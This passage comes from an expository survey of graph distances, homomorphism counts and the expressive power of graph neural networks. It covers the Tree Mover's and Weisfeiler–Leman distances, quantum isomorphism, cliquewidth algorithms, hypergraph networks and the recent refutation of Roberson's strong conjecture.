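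Böker and colleagues also prove that these networks can approximate every function of graphs that is continuous in the colour distance. Earlier theorems of this kind used edit distance and had to limit graph size, because any two non-isomorphic graphs are at least one edit apart, however large they are. The new theorem covers all graphs at once. It does not cover networks that aggregate with means or maxima, because the proofs rely on sums. The colour distance extends to graphs with vertex features, but Böker and colleagues note that the tree distance and tree densities do not readily do so. They leave a version for k-WL to future work.

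### Distances that keep the size

Two other distances compare colours in a similar way but depend on the size of the graphs. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares the tree unfoldings of the vertices. The distance between two unfoldings is the distance between the features of their roots plus the smallest total distance over all ways of matching the branches below them. A branch without a partner is matched to a blank tree, a single node whose features are all 0. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all ways of matching their vertices' unfoldings, again using blank trees for those without a partner. If every level of the trees has positive weight, the distance between the graphs is positive whenever colour refinement distinguishes them within the number of rounds corresponding to the depth of the unfoldings.

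The Tree Mover's Distance is not divided by the number of vertices n. The edge and the four-cycle, which is the complete bipartite graph with two vertices on each side, have equal homomorphism densities and colour distance 0. If every vertex has the feature 1 and all levels have weight 1, their Tree Mover's Distance after one round is 8. Two vertices of the four-cycle are matched with those of the edge and cost 1 each because they have one extra neighbour. The other two are unmatched and cost 3 each, 1 for the vertex and 2 for its neighbours.

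The next table compares three measures on the graphs with five vertices, after two rounds.

| Pair of graphs | Normalised subtree kernel (1 means equal) | Colour distance | Tree Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with a tail, four-cycle with a tail | 0.93 | 0.032 | 4 |
| Four-cycle with a tail, five-cycle | 0.79 | 0.104 | 8 |
| Triangle with a tail, five-cycle | 0.70 | 0.112 | 10 |

All three put the pairs in the same order here. They can disagree when graphs have different sizes or when many colours differ slightly.

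The Weisfeiler–Leman distance, which Chen, Lim and colleagues define in *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* (2022), depends on the proportion of each colour among a vertex's neighbours, but not on the number of neighbours. The distance between any two unlabelled regular graphs would therefore be zero, so they add the vertex's degree and the size of the graph to each vertex's label. With these labels, the distance is positive exactly when colour refinement distinguishes the graphs.

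Computing such distances is slow. The Weisfeiler–Leman distance for k rounds takes time of order k · n⁵ · log n, and Böker and colleagues give the same bound for their colour distance, which they consider impractical. They suggest using the outputs of networks as a lower bound that is faster to compute. Chen, Lim and colleagues propose a lower bound based on comparing the labels a random walk reaches after k steps, which takes time of order n³ · log(nk). Chuang and Jegelka measured 0.34 seconds per pair of molecules with about 30 atoms and 32 seconds per pair of protein graphs with about 284 vertices.

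### How well the distances predict labels

Both groups used their distances to classify graphs with support vector machines. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations, on two sets of molecules (MUTAG and PTC-MR) and one set of proteins.

| Method | Results from | MUTAG | PTC-MR | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtree kernel | Chuang and Jegelka | 90.4 ± 5.7 | 59.9 ± 4.3 | 75.0 ± 3.1 |
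| GIN | Chuang and Jegelka | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 76.2 ± 2.8 |
| Tree Mover's Distance, four levels | Chuang and Jegelka | 92.2 ± 6.0 | 66.5 ± 7.1 | 75.2 ± 2.3 |
| Subtree kernel | Chen, Lim and colleagues | 85.5 ± 1.6 | 56.2 ± 2.0 | 71.6 ± 0.6 |
| Weisfeiler–Leman distance | Chen, Lim and colleagues | 89.9 ± 6.4 | 57.9 ± 7.9 | 72.6 ± 3.1 |
| Its cheaper lower bound | Chen, Lim and colleagues | 90.0 ± 5.6 | 59.0 ± 8.3 | 68.9 ± 1.9 |

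The distances do about as well as the kernel and the network, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread. The two groups' results for the same subtree kernel differ by up to 4.9 points, so we cannot compare the two new distances across the table.

The Tree Mover's Distance was more useful for predicting when a trained network fails. Chuang and Jegelka proved that, for suitable level weights, the outputs of a GIN on two graphs differ by at most a constant times this distance. From this they derived a bound on the error on graphs unlike the training data. To test it, they sorted protein graphs by size into eight groups of 125, trained on one group and tested on the others. The loss of accuracy correlated with the distance at 0.97 when they trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 when they trained on the smallest, though each correlation is over only seven test groups. In a similar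 test with toxicity data for four groups of rodents, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for an earlier distance.

Böker and colleagues tested whether the distances between network outputs follow their colour distance. They generated 50 random graphs with 30 vertices each. Vertices in the same block are adjacent with probability 0.5, and vertices in different blocks with a probability that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 across the graphs. They then used untrained networks to compare each graph with the final one. The output distances followed the colour distance more closely when the networks were wider. This is a mild test, because if the blocks are equally large, all vertices in a graph have the same expected degree. The graphs then differ mainly in edge density, which even a very simple network can detect.

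In another experiment, they froze the random initial weights of networks with three layers of width 512 and trained only the output layers. The theory suggests this can work, because enough different networks together preserve the distances between graphs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Network | MUTAG | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI | NCI1 | PROTEINS | REDDIT-BINARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
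| GIN, trained | 79.0 | 70.0 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| GIN, random | 82.6 | 70.7 | 47.6 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| GraphConv, trained | 81.6 | 59.1 | 38.8 | 63.3 | 71.5 | 82.4 |
| GraphConv, random | 78.0 | 65.8 | 43.3 | 62.4 | 71.8 | 77.2 |

The random networks performed about as well as the trained ones on most datasets and took 20% to 46% less time to train. On REDDIT-BINARY, both random networks scored at least five points lower, so training produces useful features that 512 random ones do not provide. Adding layers improved the random networks' results at first, then worsened them.

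### Sparse graphs

Densities and the corresponding distances work well for dense graphs, in which the number of edges grows in proportion to n². But in a graph where no vertex has more than d neighbours, a tree with e edges has density at most (d/n)ᵉ, which tends to 0 as n grows. All large graphs of bounded degree are therefore close to a graph without edges. The tree distance between a cycle of length 1000 and 1000 isolated vertices is only 0.002, and any two 3-regular graphs with 1000 vertices have tree distance 0.

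Molecules and most social networks are sparse in this sense. The theorem about network outputs still holds for them, but it is not very informative, because if a network divides each sum over neighbours by n, every vertex of a large sparse graph receives an input close to 0 and the output hardly depends on the edges. Networks for molecules usually do not divide by n, so the theorem does not apply to them. Chuang and Jegelka's bound covers plain sums, but the Tree Mover's Distance it uses grows with the number of vertices that differ, so two large graphs with the same proportions can be far apart.

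## What notions of sameness come from other families of patterns?

Colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to both, and k-WL cannot distinguish them exactly when the same holds for every graph of treewidth at most k. Every other family of patterns also defines a notion of sameness, and mathematicians had already studied several of these for unrelated reasons.

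| Patterns | Notion of sameness | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| All graphs | Isomorphism | The graphs differ only in the names of their vertices |
| Treewidth at most k | k-WL-equivalence | k-WL produces each colour equally often in both graphs |
| Treedepth at most q | Equivalence in counting logic of depth q | Both graphs satisfy the same sentences with at most q nested counting quantifiers |
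| Paths | Real solutions of the fractional-isomorphism equations | A weighted matching exists, and its weights may be negative |
| Cycles and the single vertex | Equal spectra | The adjacency matrices have the same eigenvalues, equally often |
| Outerplanar graphs | First Lasserre level | A semidefinite relaxation of the isomorphism problem has a solution |
| Planar graphs | Quantum isomorphism | A matching exists whose entries are projections instead of the numbers 0 and 1 |

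The treedepth of a pattern is the smallest height of a rooted forest on its vertices in which every edge of the pattern joins a vertex to one of its ancestors. The connected patterns of treedepth at most 2 are the stars. Star counts determine the degree sequence and nothing more, so two graphs satisfy the same counting sentences of depth 2 exactly when they have the same degree sequence. The triangle has treedepth 3, so a sentence with three nested quantifiers can distinguish a six-cycle from two disjoint triangles, although colour refinement cannot.

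### Cycles and eigenvalues

Homomorphisms from the cycle of length ℓ are closed walks with ℓ steps, and their number is the trace of Aˡ, the sum of its diagonal entries, where A is the adjacency matrix of the host. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of A, then

hom(cycle of length ℓ, G) = λ₁ˡ + … + λₙˡ.

Graphs with the same eigenvalues therefore have the same cycle counts.

Conversely, suppose G and H have equally many vertices and the same homomorphism counts from all cycles. For every nonzero number μ, let d(μ) be the multiplicity of μ as an eigenvalue of G minus its multiplicity as an eigenvalue of H. Then the sum of d(μ) · μˡ over all μ is 0 for ℓ = 3, 4, 5, and so on. If G and H have r different nonzero eigenvalues between them, the first r of these equations form a Vandermonde system, up to a factor μ³ in each column. Its only solution is d(μ) = 0 for every μ. So the nonzero eigenvalues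 agree with their multiplicities, and the multiplicity of 0 agrees too because G and H have equally many vertices. The single vertex has to be in the family because adding isolated vertices to a graph changes no cycle count.

Two pairs of graphs show that neither trees nor cycles determine the other's counts.

| Graph | Eigenvalues | Homomorphisms from the path on three vertices | Homomorphisms from the triangle |
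|---|---|---|---|
| Six-cycle | 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2 | 24 | 0 |
| Two triangles | 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 24 | 12 |
| Star with four leaves | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2 | 20 | 0 |
| Four-cycle and an isolated vertex | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2 | 16 | 0 |

The first two graphs have equal counts from all trees but different eigenvalues. The last two have equal eigenvalues but different counts from the path with three vertices. Equal cycle counts therefore neither imply nor follow from equal tree counts, and the same is true of path counts. Trees and cycles have treewidth at most 2, so 2-WL-equivalent graphs have equal counts from both.

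### Planar patterns and quantum isomorphism

Quantum isomorphism uses the same equations as fractional isomorphism, AX = XB with row and column sums 1, but the entries of X are projections instead of nonnegative numbers, and 1 now stands for the identity operator. A projection is an operator that keeps the part of a vector lying in some subspace and removes the rest. If the underlying space has dimension 1, the only projections are 0 and 1, so X is an ordinary isomorphism.

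Quantum isomorphism can also be defined by a game. A referee gives each of two players a vertex, and each must answer with a vertex of the other graph, so that the players' vertices relate in the same way in both graphs. The players cannot talk to each other. The graphs are quantum isomorphic if the players can always win by measuring an entangled quantum state that they share. Mančinska and Roberson proved in 2020 that two graphs are quantum isomorphic exactly when every planar pattern has the same count in both, as Kar, Roberson and colleagues recall in *NPA Hierarchy for Quantum Isomorphism and Homomorphism Indistinguishability*.

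Some CFI graphs are quantum isomorphic but not isomorphic. For example, let the base graph B be the complete bipartite graph between three rows and three columns, so that its nine edges are the cells of a 3 by 3 table. Each fibre has four vertices, so the CFI graphs B₀ and B₁ have 24 vertices each. One column is twisted in B₁.

Filling the table with 1s and −1s would give an isomorphism if the twisted column had product −1 and every row and every other column had product 1. This is impossible, because the product of all nine cells would be 1 by rows and −1 by columns. But there is a solution in 4 by 4 matrices. Let p be the 2 by 2 matrix that swaps the two coordinates, and let q be the 2 by 2 matrix that changes the sign of the second, so that pq = −qp. The symbol ⊗ combines two matrices into one that acts on two separate factors, and 1 stands for the identity matrix.

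| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 (twisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | p ⊗ 1 | 1 ⊗ p | p ⊗ p |
| Row 2 | 1 ⊗ q | q ⊗ 1 | q ⊗ q |
| Row 3 | p ⊗ q | q ⊗ p | −(pq ⊗ pq) |

Every cell squares to the identity, and cells in the same row or column commute. The cells in each row and in each of the first two columns multiply to the identity, and those in the third column multiply to minus the identity. Physicists call this table the Mermin–Peres magic square.

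The table gives the entries of X. Entries between different fibres are 0. For (v, S) in B₀ and (v, T) in B₁, the entry is the projection onto the vectors x such that, for each edge e at v, the matrix in cell e sends x to −x if exactly one of S and T contains e, and to x otherwise. The products in the table make these projections add up to the identity in every row and column of X. To check AX = XB for an edge e = vw of B, we compare the entries of AX and XB for (v, S) and (w, T). Both are the projection onto the vectors x that the matrix in cell e sends to −x if exactly one of S and T contains e, and to x otherwise.

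B has treewidth 3, so 3-WL distinguishes these two graphs, although no planar pattern does. Neuen and Seppelt recall that every connected non-planar base graph produces a quantum isomorphic pair. Planar patterns can also distinguish graphs that k-WL cannot. The complete graph on four vertices is planar and distinguishes the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, so these two graphs are not quantum isomorphic. Large grids are planar and have large treewidth, so for every k, planar patterns distinguish some pair of k-WL-equivalent graphs. Therefore, for k ≥ 3, neither quantum isomorphism nor k-WL-equivalence implies the other. All patterns of treewidth at most 2 are planar, so quantum isomorphic graphs are 2-WL-equivalent.

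A graph is outerplanar if it stays planar when we add a vertex adjacent to all others. The corresponding test is the first level of the Lasserre hierarchy. Like the linear system for colour refinement, it has unknowns for sets of at most two vertex pairs, and it requires a matrix built from these unknowns to have no negative eigenvalue. Neuen and Seppelt proved that the class of outerplanar graphs is homomorphism-distinguishing closed, so this test is strictly weaker than 2-WL. For example, the complete bipartite graph with parts of size 2 and 3 has treewidth 2 but is not outerplanar, so 2-WL distinguishes its two CFI graphs, which have 14 vertices each, while the Lasserre test does not.

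This follows from the planar case. Suppose an outerplanar pattern F has a weak oddomorphism to this base graph. We add a new vertex to each graph, adjacent to all the old ones, and map the new vertex of F to the new vertex of the base graph. In the subgraph of F that meets the parity conditions, we join the new vertex only to the odd vertices. Each odd vertex then has one neighbour that maps to the new vertex of the base graph, each even vertex has none, and the new vertex of F is odd. This gives a weak oddomorphism from a planar graph to a non-planar one, which Roberson proved impossible.

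### How hard it is to decide

A larger family of patterns gives a finer notion of sameness, but deciding it can be easier or harder.

| Patterns | Time to decide whether two graphs with n vertices and m edges are the same |
|---|---|
| Trees | (n + m) log n |
| Treewidth at most k | nᵏ⁺¹ log n |
| Cliquewidth at most k | 4ᵏⁿ times a polynomial |
| Planar graphs | No algorithm exists |
| All graphs | Quasipolynomial, so slightly more than any fixed power of n |

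Quantum isomorphism, which corresponds to planar patterns, is the only undecidable problem in the table. It lies between two decidable ones, because trees are planar and planar graphs are a subfamily of all graphs. Trying planar patterns until two counts differ confirms that two graphs are not quantum isomorphic, but if the counts always agree, the search never ends. So no computable function of n bounds the size of the smallest planar pattern that separates two graphs with n vertices, since stopping the search at that bound would decide the problem. When any pattern is allowed, patterns with at most n vertices are enough. Kar and colleagues study a sequence of weaker tests that approach quantum isomorphism, and they show that each can be run exactly in randomised polynomial time.

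Testing whether two graphs have the same homomorphism counts from every pattern in a family can be hard even when the family has bounded treewidth. Böker, Chen, Grohe and Rattan point out that the test takes polynomial time for paths, trees and all graphs of treewidth at most k. They also constructed a family of bounded treewidth for which the problem is undecidable, even though one can quickly check whether a graph belongs to the family. Seppelt showed that the problem has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm if the family has bounded treewidth and a formula of monadic second-order logic defines it.

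Until 2026, nearly all the families with known algorithms contained only sparse graphs. Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability*, gave the first general algorithms for dense ones. A graph has cliquewidth at most k if we can build it with k colours by repeating four operations:

- create a vertex of some colour
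- place two graphs side by side
- add all edges between the vertices of two colours
- change all vertices of one colour to another

Complete graphs have cliquewidth at most 2, although their treewidth is unbounded. To enlarge a complete graph whose vertices are all red, we add a blue vertex, join it to every red vertex and recolour it red.

The algorithm colours k-tuples of sets of host vertices, whereas k-WL colours k-tuples of vertices. It uses sets because of how we count homomorphisms from these patterns. For each tuple of sets (D₁, …, Dₖ), we record the number of homomorphisms that send the pattern vertices of each colour i into Dᵢ. Placing two patterns side by side multiplies these numbers, and recolouring only changes which set the recoloured vertices must map into. When we add all edges between colours 1 and 2, a homomorphism remains valid exactly when every vertex in the image of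 colour 1 is adjacent to every vertex in the image of colour 2. We therefore need the number of homomorphisms with each exact pair of images, which we get from the recorded numbers by inclusion–exclusion over subsets.

There are 2ⁿ sets of vertices, which makes the algorithm exponential. With k = 2 and only 20 vertices, 4ᵏⁿ is about 10²⁴. But for every k, two dimensions are enough to distinguish some graphs that k-WL cannot, such as the CFI graphs of the complete graph on k + 2 vertices. Curticapean and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm for k = 2 is unlikely. Such an algorithm would imply that r mutually adjacent vertices can be found in time f(r) · nᶜ, with c independent of r, which most complexity theorists think impossible. Their reduction does not immediately extend to other values of k.

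### Databases and hypergraphs

The theorem about treewidth also has a version for relational structures. A relational structure is a set of elements with some relations, each a collection of tuples of elements, like a table in a database. A homomorphism between two structures maps elements to elements so that every tuple in a relation goes to a tuple in the same relation.

One can define the treewidth of a relational structure as the treewidth of the graph that joins any two elements occurring in the same tuple. A pattern with a single tuple of r different elements then has treewidth r − 1, although it is as simple as a pattern with one edge. Generalised hypertree width avoids this by measuring each bag of a tree decomposition by the number of tuples needed to cover its elements, so this pattern has width 1 for every r.

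Aivasiliotis and colleagues found an algorithm, k-RCR, that fails to distinguish two structures exactly when every pattern of generalised hypertree width at most k has the same homomorphism count in both. Scheidt and Schweikardt had already solved the case k = 1.

1. Form all flat tuples, which are concatenations of up to k tuples of the structure. For k = 2, the tuples ab and cac give, among others, ab, cac, abcac and cacab.
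2. Give each flat tuple a starting colour that records which relations contain it and which of its positions hold the same element.
3. In each round, add to the colour of a flat tuple t the multiset of colours of all flat tuples that share an element with t, along with the positions at which they agree with t.

For a fixed set of relations, the running time is of order Nᵏ log N, where N is the number of tuples in the structure. Aivasiliotis and colleagues mention an unconditional lower bound for k-WL by OpenAI, which suggests that the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

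Generalised hypertree width and treewidth give different tests on ordinary graphs. The complete graph on four vertices has treewidth 3 but generalised hypertree width 2, because two disjoint edges cover its vertices. The rook's graph contains this complete graph and the Shrikhande graph does not, so 2-RCR can tell them apart, while 2-WL cannot.

Neural networks for hypergraphs, whose edges may join more than two vertices, have similar limits. In *The Width Wall*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the functions such networks can represent by the generalised hypertree width of the patterns whose densities each function requires, and prove that each increase in width adds new functions. These limits apply to networks that aggregate locally and have no vertex identifiers or global encodings, and wider hidden layers or longer training do not remove them.

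Some networks lose information before the first layer because they replace each hyperedge with all pairs of its vertices. For example, the hypergraph on four vertices with all four triples as hyperedges and the one with only three of them both become the complete graph on four vertices, so these networks cannot distinguish them. Homomorphism counts do distinguish them, since the pattern with a single triple has 24 homomorphisms into the first hypergraph and 18 into the second.

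Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of replacing hyperedges with pairs on data from the US Senate, in which the co-sponsors of a bill form a hyperedge. A network that uses pairs classified 55% of the vertices correctly, and a model that uses whole hyperedges classified 93% correctly. The two models have different architectures, so the replacement may not explain the whole gap. Their illustration compares a coalition of eight senators with two blocs of four. On their own, the coalition gives 28 pairs and the two blocs give 12, so a network that uses pairs can tell them apart. They look alike only if other bills already link every senator in one bloc to every senator in the other.

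### Roberson's conjectures

In the table of notions, the families for isomorphism, k-WL, treedepth, quantum isomorphism and the Lasserre level are all closed under minors. Roberson (2022) made two conjectures about all minor-closed families.

- The strong conjecture states that every family closed under minors and disjoint unions is homomorphism-distinguishing closed.
- The weak conjecture states that if a family excludes some graph as a minor, then some non-isomorphic graphs have equal counts from all its patterns.

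The strong conjecture implies the weak one. If a family excludes a minor, it lies inside the family of all graphs without a complete minor of some size t. This larger family is closed under minors and disjoint unions and does not contain the complete graph on t vertices. The strong conjecture would then give two graphs with equal counts from the larger family, and therefore from the original one, but different counts from this complete graph, so they could not be isomorphic.

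Roberson suggested proving the strong conjecture with CFI graphs, by showing that if F has an oddomorphism to a connected graph B, then B is a minor of F. This implication was hard to test by computer even for small graphs, because programs that search for minors are slow in practice. In July 2026, Kristjánsson showed in *Oddomorphisms, Split-Off Minors, and the Strong Roberson Conjecture* that it is false.

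To build the counterexamples for complete graphs, we replace each vertex of the complete graph on n vertices with three copies, and each edge with a random one-to-one matching between the copies of its endpoints. Every vertex of the new graph has exactly one neighbour over each other vertex of the complete graph, so all vertices are odd. Since an odd number of them, three, lie over each original vertex, the projection is an oddomorphism. For large n, the new graph almost certainly has no complete minor on n vertices. Such a minor would consist of n connected groups, with three vertices each on average, and an edge between every two groups. Two groups of three have nine pairs of vertices between them, each adjacent with probability about 1/3, so there is no edge between the groups with probability about 2.6%. The chance that all of the roughly n²/2 pairs of groups have an edge between them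 shrinks much faster than the number of possible groupings grows.

*Minimum orders of clique oddomorphism counterexamples* proves that for every n ≥ 8, the smallest counterexample has exactly n + 7 vertices. No counterexample exists for n ≤ 5, and the cases n = 6 and n = 7 are open.

This ruled out one method of proof, but another pair of graphs could still have worked in place of the CFI graphs. On 2 October 2026, Kristjánsson refuted the strong conjecture, as *Minimum orders of clique oddomorphism counterexamples* reports. Closedness therefore needs a separate proof for each minor-closed family. The theorem about treewidth and the exact families of neural networks are unaffected, because their proofs do not use the conjecture. In the July paper, Kristjánsson also gives a partial replacement by defining a new relation between graphs, the split-off minor, and proving that every family closed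 under split-off minors and disjoint unions is homomorphism-distinguishing closed.

Six authors, among them Kristjánsson, Neuen, Roberson and Seppelt, proved the weak conjecture in a working paper of 14 October 2026. They show that for every t there is an N such that any graph with a weak oddomorphism to the complete graph on N vertices has a complete minor on t vertices. So if no pattern in a family has a complete minor on t vertices, none has a weak oddomorphism to the complete graph on N vertices. By Roberson's criterion, the two CFI graphs of this complete graph then have the same homomorphism count from every pattern in the family, although they are not isomorphic.

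Papers from the weeks before the proof describe the weak conjecture as open. Neuen and Seppelt had proved it in the September version of their paper for all families without a complete minor on seven vertices, and for graphs that can be drawn without crossings on a surface with a bounded number of handles. Maehara (2026) still treated it as a conjecture in *Distinguishing graphs with simple spectrum by homomorphism counts*, a week after the working paper appeared.

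Maehara shows that homomorphism counts from patterns of bounded treewidth do not identify all graphs whose eigenvalues are all different, even though isomorphism of such graphs is decidable in polynomial time. Counts from patterns without a complete minor on seven vertices do not suffice either. The proof attaches trees to CFI graphs until all eigenvalues differ, in a way that keeps the counts from any minor-closed family equal. The number seven comes from the part of the weak conjecture that was known at the time, so the full theorem should extend the result to every family that excludes a minor.

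### Beyond minors

A graph contains B as a topological minor if it contains a copy of B in which paths may replace the edges. This is stricter than containing B as a minor, so more graphs avoid it. Neuen and Seppelt prove that counts from all patterns without the complete graph on five vertices as a topological minor determine a graph up to isomorphism, but counts from all patterns without it as a minor do not.

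The proof uses patterns in which every vertex has at most three neighbours. These cannot contain the complete graph on five vertices as a topological minor, because five of their vertices would need at least four neighbours each. But every graph is a minor of such a pattern, because we can replace each vertex with a path and distribute its edges along the path. The proof then recovers the counts of minors from the counts of the patterns, which Neuen and Seppelt show is possible for any family closed under taking subgraphs and under gluing a triangle onto an edge. Gluing triangles never creates the forbidden topological minor, because a triangle meets the rest of the pattern in only two vertices.

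The triangles are essential, because Roberson showed that homomorphism counts from patterns with at most three neighbours per vertex do not determine every graph up to isomorphism. By Maehara's theorem, these counts do determine every graph whose adjacency matrix has the eigenvalue 0 at most once, which includes all graphs whose eigenvalues are distinct.

Immersions behave more like minors. In an immersion, the paths that replace the edges may share vertices but not edges. *Homomorphism counting for immersion-closed classes is not isomorphism* proves the weak statement for families that exclude some graph as an immersion. Another of Kristjánsson's October counterexamples shows that the strong statement fails here too.

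### Which notions come from pattern counts

Some notions of sameness do not come from any family of patterns. van Dobben de Bruyn and colleagues found conditions that identify the ones that do, for families in which a pattern belongs exactly when all its connected components do. Atserias, Kolaitis and Wu had asked for such conditions in 2021. Here G ≈ H means that G and H count as the same, G + H is their disjoint union and G × H is their categorical product. An equivalence relation under which isomorphic graphs are the same comes from such a family exactly when it satisfies the following conditions for all graphs G, H and K.

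1. If G ≈ H, then G × K ≈ H × K.
2. If G ≈ H, then G + K ≈ H + K.
3. If G + K ≈ H + K, then G ≈ H.
4. If r disjoint copies of G and r disjoint copies of H are the same for some r ≥ 1, then G ≈ H.
5. If G × K ≈ H × K for every complete graph K, then G ≈ H.
6. Suppose that for every ℓ there are graphs G′ and H′ with equal counts from all patterns with at most ℓ vertices, and a number r ≥ 1, such that r copies of G together with H′ are the same as r copies of H together with G′. Then G ≈ H.

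Pattern counts satisfy these conditions. A connected pattern's count adds over disjoint unions and multiplies over products, which gives the first four. For the fifth, we choose a complete graph into which the pattern has a homomorphism and divide by the number of such homomorphisms. For the sixth, we choose ℓ at least as large as the pattern. The counts for G′ and H′ then cancel, and dividing by r leaves equal counts for G and H.

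The converse is harder to prove. The proof treats graphs like the variables of polynomials, with disjoint union as addition and the categorical product as multiplication. A connected pattern then assigns a number to every graph by counting homomorphisms, much like substituting numbers for variables. Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a theorem about the common zeros of polynomials, describes the relations that arise from such assignments in general. The sixth condition singles out the assignments that count homomorphisms.

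First-order logic without counting fails the third condition. A sentence with two nested quantifiers can express that a graph has at least two vertices, so it separates one isolated vertex from two. But if we add many isolated vertices to both graphs, no sentence with few quantifiers separates them.

The sixth condition is necessary because some relations satisfy the first five but don't come from any family of patterns. One example counts two graphs as the same if their adjacency matrices have the same rank. The first five conditions hold because ranks add over disjoint unions and multiply over products. But a blow-up with two copies of every vertex preserves the rank and multiplies the number of homomorphisms from a pattern with f vertices by 2ᶠ, so no pattern could belong to the family.

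Cycles give a counterexample to the sixth condition. The rank of a cycle is its length, or its length minus 2 if the length is a multiple of 4. For odd N, two cycles of length 2N therefore have total rank 4N, while one cycle of length 4N has rank 4N − 2. Patterns with fewer than 2N vertices do not separate the two shorter cycles from the long one. A single edge has rank 2, so the edge together with the long cycle has the same rank as an isolated vertex together with the two shorter cycles. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the sixth condition would require the edge and the isolated vertex to have equal rank, but their ranks are 2 and 0.

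Seppelt proved that an equivalence relation defined by homomorphism counts comes from a minor-closed family of patterns exactly when any two equivalent graphs have equivalent complements.

Checking even the first two conditions can be very hard. Call two graphs hypomorphic if they have the same number of edges and we can match their vertices so that deleting any vertex from one graph and its match from the other leaves isomorphic graphs. The reconstruction conjecture of Kelly and Ulam, open since the 1940s, states that hypomorphic graphs are isomorphic. Van Dobben de Bruyn and colleagues show that the conjecture is true exactly when hypomorphism satisfies the second condition, and also exactly when it satisfies the first. For the second condition, if the conjecture is true, then hypomorphism is the same as isomorphism, which satisfies the condition. Conversely, suppose that hypomorphism satisfies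 the condition and that G and H are hypomorphic. Adding a disjoint copy of the same graph K to each gives two disconnected hypomorphic graphs, G + K and H + K. The conjecture has been proved for disconnected graphs with at least three vertices, so G + K and H + K are isomorphic, and removing K shows that G and H are isomorphic.
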